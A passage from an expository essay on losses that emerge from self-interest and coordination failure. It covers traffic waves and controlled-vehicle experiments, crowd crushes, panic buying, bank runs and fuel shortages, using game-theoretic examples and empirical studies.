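| 0.8 seconds | 25% | 28 km/h |

Drivers who adjusted in half a second could follow one second behind the car ahead without making slowdowns worse. Whether a slowdown gets worse depends only on the ratio of these two times, so one can blame the same jam on drivers following too closely or reacting too slowly.

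In real traffic, oscillations do not always grow at a constant rate from one car to the next. In one series of measurements in *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018), they roughly tripled between the first car and the ninth, equivalent to growth of 15 per cent per car. At that rate they would have grown more than sixfold again by the 22nd car, but they grew by only about 60 per cent. Random variation in how people drive may also matter. *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic* (2025) concerns waves that start because of such variation.

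### Cars on a ring

*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) describes a long dispute about jams that have no visible cause. Some traffic engineers believe that every jam starts at a bottleneck, and that people who report "phantom" jams have not looked far enough to find it. Physicists began to argue in the 1990s that steady traffic can also break down by itself.

In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues in Japan published an experiment on traffic without bottlenecks. They asked the drivers of 22 cars to go round a 230-metre circular track at a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars briefly had to stop. The jam moved backwards round the track at the same speed as jams on a motorway.

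The drivers had no reason to compete, since they had no destination and no other lane to move into. They did follow closely, with an average gap of six metres, or 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h, if a car is about 4.5 metres long. But the experimenters set that average by choosing the track and the number of cars. On a ring, a driver who drops back from the car ahead only gets closer to the one behind.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. One car could control its own speed. In the first test, it held a set speed whenever that was safe and slowed down when it got too close to the car in front. The researchers switched this control on after a wave had formed and tried several set speeds.

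| Stage of the first test | Variation in speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| One car set to 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| One car set to 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| One car set to 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| One car set to 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
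| Control off again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At 7.5 m/s, the controlled car almost exactly matched the cars' average speed and rarely had to brake, so the cars behind it rarely did either. At 8 m/s, it repeatedly caught up with the car ahead and had to slow down, which brought the wave back.

The savings in fuel and braking are large. The gain in traffic flow is less certain, because the test's highest flow came after the researchers had switched the control off, while a new wave was forming. In another test, where the car calculated the average speed from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, fuel use fell by 28 per cent, but flow also fell slightly.

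A human driver can also smooth out the wave. In the remaining test, a trained driver kept to a steady speed that an observer had calculated from the previous lap. Fuel use fell by 22 per cent and hard braking by 76 per cent, and the wave returned when he went back to driving like the others. Stern and colleagues had told the other drivers to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap opened, to keep them from smoothing out the wave themselves. The experiment therefore cannot show how often ordinary drivers would do so.

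### A hundred cars near Nashville

The ring experiments also had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times the usual number on a real road, according to Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*.

The largest test on an open road took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* reports that the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities, put 100 specially equipped cars on the motorway. Their cruise control took account of both the car in front and estimated traffic conditions further ahead. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes the site, a 4.2-mile stretch where 276 cameras can track nearly every vehicle and regularly record waves in the morning rush.

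The consortium hoped to make traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient. In *CIRCLES*, Vanderbilt University's description of the project, the team reports that the trial showed that controlling about 5 per cent of the cars can smooth waves. Ji and colleagues list a field test by Jang and colleagues, apparently this one, in which carbon dioxide emissions fell by 12 to 16 per cent. Simulations with recorded motorway traffic had suggested a 35 per cent fall.

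The field result is encouraging but not conclusive. Researchers use the cars' movements to calculate the energy savings, so the result depends heavily on the accuracy of their energy models, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) points out. Traffic also varies from day to day, and nobody can observe how the same morning would have gone without the controlled cars.

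Ji and colleagues estimated the effect of perfect smoothing on the same motorway. They used nine weeks of rush-hour data to reconstruct the path of a typical car through each wave, then calculated a smoother path with the same start, end and travel time. On the smoother path, the car never got ahead of its original position or fell more than a tenth of a mile behind it. Cars would emit 10 to 14 per cent less carbon dioxide this way, depending on the lane, and lorries would save about twice as much. Because travel times are held constant, these figures include only the extra fuel use and pollution that the waves cause, not the lost time.

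### Greedy drivers or slow ones?

Self-interest probably contributes to stop-and-go waves on real motorways. Someone who follows at one second instead of two gets to work one second earlier, but may turn a slight slowdown into a long wave for the drivers behind. Lane changes can also trigger waves and make them stronger. A driver who moves into a faster lane gains a little time, but the driver behind has to brake. Such a lane change creates the same kind of externality as slowing down to look at an accident.

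However, following closely is not always greedy. If everyone kept a gap of two seconds, a lane could carry at most 1,800 cars an hour, and any others would have to wait. Drivers who cared about everyone's travel time might therefore accept shorter gaps and some risk of waves when the road is full.

Most drivers also have little to gain from a wave. Stern and colleagues note that a car travelling at the average speed covers the same distance in the same time with less braking. A driver on the ring who learned to do this would save fuel for himself and everyone else. The waste on the ring is therefore a loss outside equilibrium, caused mainly by slow reactions and not knowing the average speed.

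To smooth out a stop-and-go wave, a driver has to slow down early and let a gap open, up to 320 metres long in some methods. When there is another lane, other drivers can move into the gap. This happened in earlier field experiments, where impatient drivers behind also followed too closely. The driver who left the gap then loses his place while others benefit from the smoother traffic, so he has a reason to close up even if he knows exactly how to stop the wave.

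Self-interested drivers can sometimes all go faster because of how they choose lanes. *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) models two groups, such as cars and lorries, that each claim part of the road's width. If their claims add up to more than the full width, the groups mix and travel at one speed. Suppose that, in separate lanes, cars would need 60 per cent of the road to match their mixed speed and lorries would need 30 per cent. If they separated, the remaining 10 per cent would let both groups go faster. Separate lanes are then an equilibrium, but so is mixed traffic, because neither group can separate while the other claims the whole road. The paper also reports evidence from recorded motorway traffic that drivers sometimes separate in this way.

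### Stepping aside

People on foot can block each other by not looking ahead. Fang, Qin and colleagues (2012) simulated this in *Jamming transition of point-to-point traffic through cooperative mechanisms*, using a square grid where each square can hold one mover. Each mover has a randomly chosen destination and always takes the free neighbouring square closest to that destination. If two movers meet head-on, both may step to the same side and meet again, like two people in a corridor. On a grid of 400 by 400 squares, traffic jammed once movers filled about 5 per cent of the squares, or about 8,000.

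Fang and colleagues then added a rule that when two movers meet in this way, one steps aside and the other stands still. This raised the breaking point to about 6 per cent, or 9,600 movers. Movement became slightly slower on average, but more movers reached their destinations.

A second rule looked equally cooperative but had the opposite effect. When several movers wanted the same square, the one with the fewest alternatives chose first and the others took another square if they could. More movers were in motion at any time, but fewer arrived because they made so many detours. Measuring only movement would therefore have favoured the worse rule. On the largest grid, jams under this rule began at about 2 per cent.

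Detours are useful in moderation, though. In a version where movers took only the shortest path and waited if it was blocked, 25 movers on a 50-by-50 grid were completely stuck within 1,000 steps. When movers went around each other, 175 could still move freely after 10,000 steps.

These movers are greedy only in the sense of being short-sighted. Their jam is mainly a coordination failure, because they gain nothing from blocking each other and can disagree only about who steps aside, which the first rule often settles at random.

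### Cones in a bottle

The psychologist Alexander Mintz tested whether incentives alone could cause a jam. In *Non-Adaptive Group Behavior* (1951), he argued that people at a fire exit benefit from waiting their turn as long as the others wait too. Once a few people push, those who wait may not get out, so pushing becomes the sensible choice for everyone. Mintz offered this explanation in place of the common view that people block exits because fear spreads and they stop thinking.

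Mintz put cones in a large glass bottle and gave each person in a group of about 15 to 21 a string attached to one of them. Only one cone could pass through the neck at a time, and cones that arrived together got stuck. In some groups, water rose from the bottom of the bottle, and people won a small sum if their cone came out dry or paid a small fine if it got wet. Mintz offered other groups no individual rewards and told them that the task measured how well they could cooperate.

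More than half of the groups with rewards and fines produced jams, while the cooperative groups had no serious ones. Mintz also had accomplices scream in some trials to create excitement, but this had little effect. Nobody was in danger and the sums were small, so terror cannot explain the jams. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the cooperative groups also heard a different description of the task.

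Whether the players' interests conflict depends on how much time they have. Suppose there are 20 cones and one can leave every second. If the water takes 30 seconds to reach them, everyone can get out dry by taking turns, and nobody gains by pushing unless others push. This is a coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium. If the water takes only ten seconds, half of the players will lose even in a perfect queue. The eleventh player in line has a reason to push in, although the resulting jam may leave nearly all the cones in the water. Players who cared about the total number of dry cones would still queue, so self-interest causes the loss in this case.

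### Whether hurrying slows everyone down

*Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000) models a crowd at a door with forces between bodies. Each simulated person accelerates towards a desired speed and tries to keep some distance from others. When two people touch, their bodies push each other apart, and friction resists their sliding past each other. The friction is proportional to how tightly they are pressed together.

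The researchers had 200 simulated people leave a room 15 metres square through a door one metre wide. The room emptied faster as people tried to move faster, up to a desired speed of about 1.5 metres per second. Above that speed, trying to move faster made the room empty more slowly. People pressed together in an arch around the door, which held them all back until it broke and another formed. This became known as the "faster-is-slower" effect.

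Everyone in such a simulation hurries equally, so it does not show whether one person gains by pushing harder than the rest. An aircraft evacuation experiment by Muir, Bottomley and Marrison (1996), *Effects of Motivation and Cabin Configuration on Emergency Aircraft Evacuation Behavior and Rates of Egress*, comes closer. In its competitive trials, volunteers received a bonus if they were in the first half to get out. Competing could not increase the group's total earnings, because only half could win the bonus. Competition slowed the evacuation when the passage was narrower than about 70 centimetres and sped it up when the passage was wider.

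Later experiments at doors also had mixed results. Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues found in *Experimental Evidence of the "Faster Is Slower" Effect* (2014) that students took longer to leave through a narrow door when they were allowed to push. Some of the same researchers found the effect in sheep passing through a gate and in grains sliding through an opening, so it can occur without anyone calculating their chances of getting out. But Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini found in *When "Push" Does Not Come to "Shove"* (2019) that groups who hurried generally got out sooner.

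These results are compatible if the effect occurs only when people push hard at a narrow exit, as the physical explanation suggests. People walking briskly towards a wide door don't get in each other's way. Telling everyone in a burning building to slow down would therefore be wrong, but people at a narrow door should avoid pressing together.

### The dispute over panic

Many psychologists object to the word "panic" for crowds in danger. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for Themselves?*, interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. The survivors described much more helping and orderly behaviour than selfishness, and many had felt united with the people around them, even strangers. Survivors may forget or leave out their own selfish acts, and those who died could not be interviewed. Still, the accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that people in danger usually fight each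 other to reach the exit.

Crushes can also have causes unrelated to the victims' behaviour. At Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield in 1989, police opened an exit gate to relieve crowding outside, and fans walked through a tunnel into enclosures that were already full. Ninety-seven people died. In 2016, an inquest jury found failures by the police and rejected the claim that the fans' behaviour had contributed.

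Helbing later reached a similar conclusion about the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg where 21 people died in 2010. In *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), he and Mukerji found that overcrowding and poor organisation explained the deaths better than panic did. In a crowd that dense, a push travels from body to body, and people lose control over where they move.

Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Collective Oscillations in Massive Human Crowds*, measured such movements by filming a packed square in Pamplona at the opening of the San Fermín festival. Above a certain density, groups of hundreds of people began to move together in slow loops of about 18 seconds, without anyone directing them. The crowd was celebrating, so neither fear nor a race for the exit can have started the movement. The researchers found similar oscillations in footage of the Love Parade.

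Crowds can also become disordered where there is more room. In *Order–Disorder Transition in Multidirectional Crowds* (2025), Bacik, Sobota and colleagues studied people crossing an open space from opposite sides. The walkers form lanes without planning to when nearly all of them go straight ahead, but if their directions differ by more than about 13 degrees, the lanes break up and people have to dodge each other. This can happen just because people are heading to different places.

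A psychologist's claim that people behaved well is therefore compatible with a physicist's claim that their movements caused the crush. Someone at the back of a crowd who takes half a step forward adds to the pressure at the front but cannot see that anyone there is in trouble, so even a person who cared about everyone equally might take the same step. Organisers can prevent crushes by limiting numbers and watching the density, but asking people to be less selfish would not help.

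### Which of these losses come from self-interest

Mintz's bottle meets all four conditions of non-cooperative emergence when there is too little time for everyone to get a cone out. Each player tries to save his own cone, nobody wants the jam, and players with the same information who cared about the group's total would take turns. A narrow exit with a bonus for the first half of the people to get out probably qualifies too, although the experiment did not measure what each person gained by pushing.

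Stop-and-go waves only partly fit the definition of non-cooperative emergence. On the ring, nobody gains from the wave, and a driver who learns to smooth it benefits from doing so. More considerate drivers with the same reactions and knowledge would still produce the wave, so it doesn't meet the condition that self-interest causes the loss. On a motorway, drivers who cut into gaps or follow closely to protect their place do gain at others' expense, and the loss they cause fits the definition. No experiment has yet measured how much of the total loss comes from this behaviour.

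Losses emerge among the simulated walkers on the grid and in most dense crowds without an important conflict of interest. The walkers need a rule for giving way, and the crowds need fewer people per square metre. Phan gives traffic jams as an example but doesn't distinguish between kinds. The queue at Vickrey's bottleneck fits his definition much better than the wave on Sugiyama's ring, although the two would look alike to a driver in either.

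## Panic buying and bank runs

Some shortages happen because people expect them. If shoppers think a shop is about to run out of toilet paper, they buy extra, and the shop runs out. Panic buying differs from the queue at Vickrey's bottleneck because the same shoppers, with the same needs and stock, could have kept shopping normally, and none would have had a reason to do otherwise.

### A shop with 120 packs

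Suppose a shop gets 120 packs of toilet paper a week and has 100 customers, each shopping for one household and normally buying one pack. They arrive in random order. If a share *h* of them take two packs, the average household takes 1 + *h*, and the shelf is empty after 120/(1 + *h*) households. Once *h* exceeds 0.2, the share of households that find nothing is

1 − 1.2/(1 + *h*).

A household must decide whether to take a spare pack in case the shelf is empty next week. It loses 1 unit, in money and bother, by storing the spare and 10 by going without for a week, so the spare is worth taking when the risk of an empty shelf exceeds 10 per cent. If the household expects others to shop next week as they do this week, this happens when *h* exceeds one third.

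| Share buying two | Packs wanted | Households that find nothing | Expected loss without a spare | Is a spare worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | none | 0 | No |
| 20% | 120 | none | 0 | No |
| 30% | 130 | 8% | 0.8 | No |
| 33% | 133 | 10% | 1 | Makes no difference |
| 50% | 150 | 20% | 2 | Yes |
| 100% | 200 | 40% | 4 | Yes |

The tipping point is one third. If households expect fewer than a third of the others to buy two packs, nobody wants a spare and the share buying two falls to zero. If they expect more than a third to do so, everyone wants a spare and the share rises to 100 per cent. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and both are stable because a few households behaving differently do not give the rest a reason to change. There is no loss when nobody buys a spare. When everyone tries to buy two, 60 households get two packs each and 40 get none, so the loss for the week is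 40 × 10 + 60 × 1 = 460.

Real households differ in how much they need and how much they can store, which makes the tipping point less sharp. Some also go back to the shop the next day. The least realistic assumption is that next week will be like this week. The 60 households with a spare could stay at home next week, leaving plenty for the other 40, so a rush tends to end once cupboards are full. A household that foresaw this would have less reason to stock up, but it would have to know when the rush would end.

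### Beliefs as well as self-interest

A household that expects the others to buy only one pack each wants only one itself, whereas an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting even if it expects the other to cooperate. Self-interest alone therefore isn't enough to start a rush. Households also have to believe that others will buy extra, and once enough of them believe it, their own extra buying makes the belief true.

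Self-interest still matters once the rush has begun. When everyone is taking two packs, a spare is worth 4 to a household and costs 1, so a household that leaves it on the shelf gives up 3. Because the next customers also take two each, leaving the pack saves, on average, half a household from going without, which is worth at least 5. A household that cared about everyone equally would therefore leave it, even if it was as pessimistic as its neighbours. The rush thus meets the conditions for non-cooperative emergence. It is also a coordination failure, so better information about what others will do could prevent it without making anyone more generous.

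If deliveries really do fall below 90 packs, more than 10 per cent of households will find nothing even if nobody takes a spare. A spare is then worth having whatever the others do, so the good equilibrium disappears. The fall in deliveries causes part of the loss, and hoarding adds to it.

### Bank runs

A bank that lends out its customers' savings can also fail because people expect it to. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard model, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains it with a numerical example.

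One hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that pay $2 per dollar if they run to the end but return only the original dollar if stopped early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who they will be. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Cautious people prefer this to investing directly, which would pay $1 early or $2 at the end, because they get more if they turn out to need the money early.

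If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank has to stop $32 worth of projects. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors $1.81. But every early withdrawal leaves less for those who wait.

| Share withdrawing early | Left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25% | $1.81 |
| 40% | $1.63 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 |
| 70% | $0.69 |
| 79% or more | nothing |

A depositor who expects more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to withdraw does better to withdraw too, even if he doesn't need the money. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank stops all its projects and has only $100 to pay out, so about 78 people get their $1.28 and nearly all the others get nothing. The total paid out falls from $168 to $100. Somebody will eventually use the packs hoarded from the shop, but a bank run destroys the return on the projects the bank had to stop.

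A bank could protect itself against runs by promising only $1 per dollar deposited for early withdrawals. Diamond and Dybvig point out that its customers would then do no better than by investing for themselves. Promising more than $1 makes the bank useful to customers but also vulnerable to runs.

More than 31 of the 75 depositors who could wait must withdraw for a run to occur, so going from calm to a run takes a large change in beliefs. Diamond therefore argues that the trigger must be something that nearly everyone sees and believes others have seen. A newspaper story about the bank can be enough. Even depositors who know the story is false may run, because they expect others to act on it.

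The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California in March 2023 partly fits this pattern. The bank announced on 8 March that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it on 10 March. Most of the money was in accounts above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Many customers were technology companies with the same investors and advisers, so they heard the same warnings at about the same time.

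The run on Silicon Valley Bank fits the model only partly, because the bank in the model is healthy until people run. Higher interest rates had cut the market value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds so far that it could hardly have repaid everyone by selling them. Depositors had good reason to worry about the bank itself as well as about other depositors withdrawing, and it is unclear from their withdrawals which worry came first.

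### Which equilibrium occurs

Diamond and Dybvig's model shows that a run is possible but doesn't predict when one will happen. In the model, a run starts with a shift in expectations, "which could depend on almost anything". Many economists found this unsatisfactory. The theory of global games, introduced by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in 1993, offers an answer by assuming that each person has imprecise and slightly different information about the situation. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the theory in 1998 to explain when speculators attack a currency.

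Suppose the households don't know how many packs the shop has, and each makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate. With fewer than 90 packs, a spare is always worth having. With more than 180, it never is, because even in a full rush fewer than 10 per cent of households would go without. Between 90 and 180, either outcome would be possible if everyone knew the exact number.

But a household whose estimate is just above 90 knows that many others have estimates below 90 and will certainly buy extra, so it buys extra too. Households with slightly higher estimates can foresee this and do the same, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from 180, where households can count on others to stay calm, and the two chains of reasoning meet at a single estimate.

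A household whose estimate is exactly that number can't tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates. It therefore considers every share of hoarders, from none to all, equally likely. Averaged over these possibilities, the risk of finding nothing is 10 per cent when the shop has about 140 packs. The theory therefore predicts a rush below about 140 packs and none above, so the shop with 120 would have one even though it has more than enough for everyone's normal needs.

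This makes runs less arbitrary, because they should happen when stocks are low or a bank's investments are doing badly, even if neither problem is bad enough to cause a failure by itself. A small piece of bad news can also have a large effect near the point where runs begin. But the prediction depends on people relying mostly on private information. If everyone sees the same minister on television or the same photograph of an empty shelf, and knows that the others have seen it, a run and no run can both become possible again.

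### Who emptied the shelves in 2020

During the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, British newspapers blamed shortages on a few greedy shoppers buying very large quantities. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) tested this explanation using data from about 17,000 households that scanned the barcodes of everything they brought home.

Spending on staples such as pasta, rice and tinned food began to rise sharply at the end of February 2020. On 14 March, nine days before the national lockdown, it was more than 80 per cent higher than on the same day in 2019. Over the four weeks before lockdown, households bought more than twice as much soap as a year earlier and about 50 per cent more dried pasta. Purchases of 30 of the 138 kinds of product rose by more than 25 per cent.

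About 70 per cent of the rise in purchases of those 30 products came from households buying them on more occasions, mostly households that would not normally have bought the product in those four weeks. Households did not shop much more often, but they were more likely to buy these products when they did. They typically bought only 5 to 15 per cent more than usual each time, so extreme purchases account for little of the rise.

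Most households don't buy pasta every week, so sales can rise sharply without anyone buying more than one packet. If 30 out of 100 households buy a packet in a normal week and 43 do so one week, sales rise by 43 per cent. Shops that keep little stock and rely on frequent deliveries can run out after such a rise.

The richest group of households increased its purchases of the 30 products by 54 per cent and the poorest by 33 per cent. The loss therefore probably fell more heavily on people who couldn't afford to stock up, or who arrived after others had stocked up.

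These data are strong evidence of what people bought, and who bought it, but not of why. Some of the extra buying made sense regardless of what others did, because people expected to eat more meals at home, and spending on staples did stay above its earlier level during lockdown. The data also record only what people managed to buy, so they leave out those who wanted two packets and found an empty shelf.

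### British fuel shortages

*Fuel Panics* (Upton and Nuttall, 2013) estimates that the tanks of all vehicles in the United Kingdom can hold 1.9 billion litres, about three times as much as the underground tanks of its filling stations. It suggests that in a panic, drivers fill the average tank from 40 to 85 per cent full. This would take about 855 million litres, which is more than all the stations can hold and about ten days' normal sales.

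In September 2000, farmers and lorry drivers blockaded refineries and depots in protest against the price of diesel. Most depots had effectively closed by 11 September, and 90 per cent of filling stations had by 13 September. Upton and Nuttall calculate that without panic buying it should have taken about five days for even half of the independent stations to run dry. The blockade caused a real shortage, but drivers who filled up early made it arrive much sooner and left the remaining fuel in their own tanks.

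In March 2012, UK petrol stations ran out of fuel even though supply was never interrupted. Tanker drivers were considering a strike, which never took place, and a government minister, Francis Maude, advised people to keep some extra fuel in a jerry can. The first stations had run out the day before he spoke, and the shortage then spread across the country. Of all fuel shortages, this one most closely resembles the example of the shop with 120 packs.

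The fuel shortage of September 2021 falls between the two. The oil company BP said it had to close a few of its stations because of a shortage of tanker drivers. Within days, the trade association for independent stations reported that as many as two thirds of its members were out of fuel. The shortage of drivers was real, but it had existed for months without emptying the stations.

Upton and Nuttall simulated the first two episodes with 4,500 cars and ten filling stations on a ring-shaped road. A car normally refuels when its tank is almost empty. A driver who sees a queue, or hears of one from an acquaintance, may panic and start refuelling at the end of every trip. The researchers briefly delayed deliveries to one station and added up the time all the cars spent queueing.

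When drivers relied only on what they saw, the delay grew into a shortage around the whole ring, with a total of 10,200 units of queueing time. When they also passed on news, and were as likely to mention well-stocked stations as queues, the total was only 514, because drivers near the empty station learned that there was fuel elsewhere. But when drivers were 15 per cent less likely to pass on good news than bad, the panic continued long after the last queue had disappeared.

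The simulation is useful for showing what can happen, but its drivers' only goal is to get fuel, and a single report of a queue can make them panic-buy. Upton and Nuttall present its results as hypotheses to test on real shortages.

### Fuel buying in 2026

Motorists in several countries rushed to buy fuel after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026 and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In these episodes, it is hard to distinguish a shortage caused by panic buying from one caused by reduced supply.

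On 19 March, 80 of the roughly 3,000 filling stations in New South Wales had no diesel and 40 had no petrol, mainly because of panic buying, according to The Straits Times' *Australia calls for calm as Middle East war fans anxiety*. Malay Mail's *Fuel stations run dry in Victoria and NSW* (2026) reports that five days later, 165 had no diesel and 298 lacked at least one kind of petrol. The government insisted that shipments were arriving on schedule. But drivers had some reason to be afraid, because Australia had only about 30 days of diesel in storage, though a treaty required it to hold 90 days of net oil imports.

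Petrol sales in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh were 29 million litres on 26 March, compared with 15 million a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Numbers prove panic buying syndrome, no real shortage* reports that the state head of Indian Oil, a government-owned company, blamed panic buying alone. Oil companies have an interest in blaming their customers, however. The same article notes that the companies had started to demand payment in advance, so many stations ordered less fuel and ran out within hours. In the shop example, this is equivalent to putting fewer packs on the shelf, which lowers the tipping point.

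When a station runs out of fuel, its customers go to others. In southern Thailand, some stations reported that demand rose by 200 to 300 per cent after others nearby ran out, according to Pattaya Mail's *Panic fuel buying hits parts of Thailand*. Even a short rush can empty stations. In Denmark, several were dry on the morning of 2 December 2026, the day after a chain with 280 stations sold twice as much as usual (Børding, 2026, *Tankstationer løb tør*).

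Some drivers had a reason to fill up that didn't depend on what other drivers did. The Citizen's *'Behave!'* (2026) reports that South African drivers queued ahead of a price rise of 3.06 rand per litre on 1 April, and that a cabinet minister said stations were using up a week's supply in three days. Filling a 50-litre tank a day early saved 153 rand, and keeping fuel in a car costs almost nothing. A driver who knows the date of a price rise gains by filling up whatever the others do, so this case resembles a prisoner's dilemma more than the shop does. Thai drivers expected a cut in fuel subsidies. Orange City Life's *Fuel panic-buying driven by price fears, not supply* reports that the economist Tim Neal, who has studied panic buying, thought expected price rises had started the rush in Australia and fears about supply had then added to it.

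Russia had a different problem later in the year. Moscow filling stations brought back purchase limits in August, while Ukraine was attacking Russian refineries, according to Business Standard's *Moscow fuel stations reimpose purchase limits amid shortages* (2026). Meduza's *Russia’s Leningrad region will limit fuel purchases to 30 liters* (2026) reports that about one in five small and independent stations in the region were out of operation in September. Hoarding by drivers may have made these shortages worse, but ending it would not have restored production at damaged refineries.

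### Panic and greed

Shoppers and depositors may be frightened, but stocking up or withdrawing money is a reasonable response if they expect others to do the same. Neal makes the same point about fuel. A depositor who leaves his money in the bank while everyone else withdraws loses his savings. The word "panic" is therefore misleading here, as it is for crowds in emergencies, because it suggests that people have stopped thinking.

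The word "panic" describes how people form their beliefs better than how they act on them. In Upton and Nuttall's simulation, biased news keeps drivers afraid when there is nothing left to fear. Something similar may happen to real people who see many pictures of empty shelves and none of full ones. But someone who overestimates the danger can still respond sensibly to what they believe.

Calling panic buyers greedy is mostly unfair too. O'Connell and colleagues found that the typical hoarding household in March 2020 bought one packet of pasta that it would otherwise have bought later or not at all. Such a household is greedy by Phan's definition, since it ignores the effect on others, but it is far-sighted. Exceptions include a customer in Thailand who tried to fill a 200-litre drum with fuel, and traders there who allegedly hired people to buy fuel for resale across the border.

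Calling people greedy can also lead officials to choose the wrong remedy. An appeal to behave responsibly might shame a few people with full trolleys, but it has little effect on the thousands who each bought one extra packet and don't think it is about them.

### Moving the tipping point

Let *s* be the number of packs per household, *c* the cost of keeping a spare and *g* the cost of going without. In the shop, the share of households that has to hoard before others should join in is

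*s* / (1 − *c*/*g*) − 1.

The table shows how various changes would affect it.

| Change to the shop | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 150 packs instead of 120 | 67% |
| 100 packs instead of 120 | 11% |
| An extra charge of 2 for a second pack | 71% |
| Customers expect the price to rise by 1 next week | 20% |
| A substitute cuts the cost of going without from 10 to 5 | 50% |
| A limit of one pack per household | No rush is possible |
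| A truthful announcement that there is enough for normal needs | 33% |

A limit of one pack works perfectly in the shop, but real limits are looser. O'Connell and colleagues calculated what would have happened if British supermarkets had allowed only two packs per purchase throughout the four weeks before lockdown. Sales of the 30 products would have risen by 34 per cent instead of 44. The calculation overstates the limit's effect because it assumes that nobody would have switched brands or returned the next day. Supermarkets introduced limits only in the last days before lockdown, when demand was already falling. A stricter limit would have reduced sales more, but it would also have hurt large families and people shopping for a neighbour.

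Limits did better in Upton and Nuttall's simulation, where a cap of half a tank per visit cut total queueing from 2,200 units to 410. But the cap mainly affected drivers who had almost run out, since those topping up needed less than half a tank anyway. Allowing only cars with tanks at least half empty to refuel cut queueing to 500 and turned away the people who were topping up, but someone would have to check every fuel gauge. Letting cars with odd and even number plates refuel on alternate days raised queueing to 6,700, because drivers who weren't panicking filled up early to avoid running out on the wrong day.

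More supply raises the tipping point, but in another simulation, sending as many tankers as the stations requested ended the first shortage quickly and then caused a worse one. The cars had all filled up together, so they all needed fuel again at the same time. Total queueing was 25,900 units, compared with 9,200 with a cap on the number of tankers. Upton and Nuttall suspect that extra deliveries after the blockades of 2000 had a similar effect.

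Reassurance does not move the tipping point and can work only by changing what people expect others to do. Telling people that there is enough for everyone does little to reassure those who believe their neighbours are already queuing. In Hyderabad in March 2026, long queues continued while officials repeatedly said that supplies were normal, and "no stock" signs at some stations drew bigger crowds to the others, according to Deccan Herald's *Hyderabad fuel panic*. Accurate local information about which stations have fuel seems more promising, since it helped in the simulation. Suppressing bad news also worked in the simulation, but Upton and Nuttall reject censorship on ethical grounds and because people who discovered it would panic more.

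Higher prices discourage hoarding only if they are temporary. A household that will pay the same high price next week saves nothing by waiting, and one that expects a further rise has more reason to buy now. A shop would therefore have to raise its price immediately and tell customers that it would soon fall. Retailers rarely try this. In 2000, fuel companies feared being accused of profiteering. Drivers also buy almost as much fuel when it becomes more expensive. A surcharge on the second pack hurts poor households less than a general price rise, but customers can avoid it by making another trip.

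For banks, deposit insurance can remove the tipping point. If the government guarantees the $1.81 for waiting, a depositor who doesn't need the money has no reason to withdraw, however many others do. If depositors believe the guarantee, there is no run and the government may never have to pay. Diamond and Dybvig see the government as the natural insurer because it can raise taxes. Taxes can't immediately supply toilet paper or diesel, so a similar guarantee for goods is credible only if there are enough reserves to back it.

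A bank can also stop payments once 25 people have withdrawn, which leaves $1.81 for each person who waits. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people really need their money. If 30 do, five of them can't withdraw it. Diamond and Dybvig found that deposit insurance can still achieve the best outcome when this number is uncertain.

In 2009 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said deposit insurance had made runs by ordinary savers largely obsolete, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness*. The Cato Institute's *Modeling Legend or Trouble* reports that the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's paper, and that the paper probably contributed to the increase.

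The main side effect of deposit insurance is that insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money, so its managers can take more risk. *Bank Runs*, a later extension of the model, weighs this problem against the benefit of preventing runs. Limits on coverage are meant to keep large depositors watchful, but they also give those depositors a reason to run. Large depositors ran at Silicon Valley Bank, and two days after it closed, the US authorities guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the limit.

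## How learning agents settle into outcomes that are bad for all

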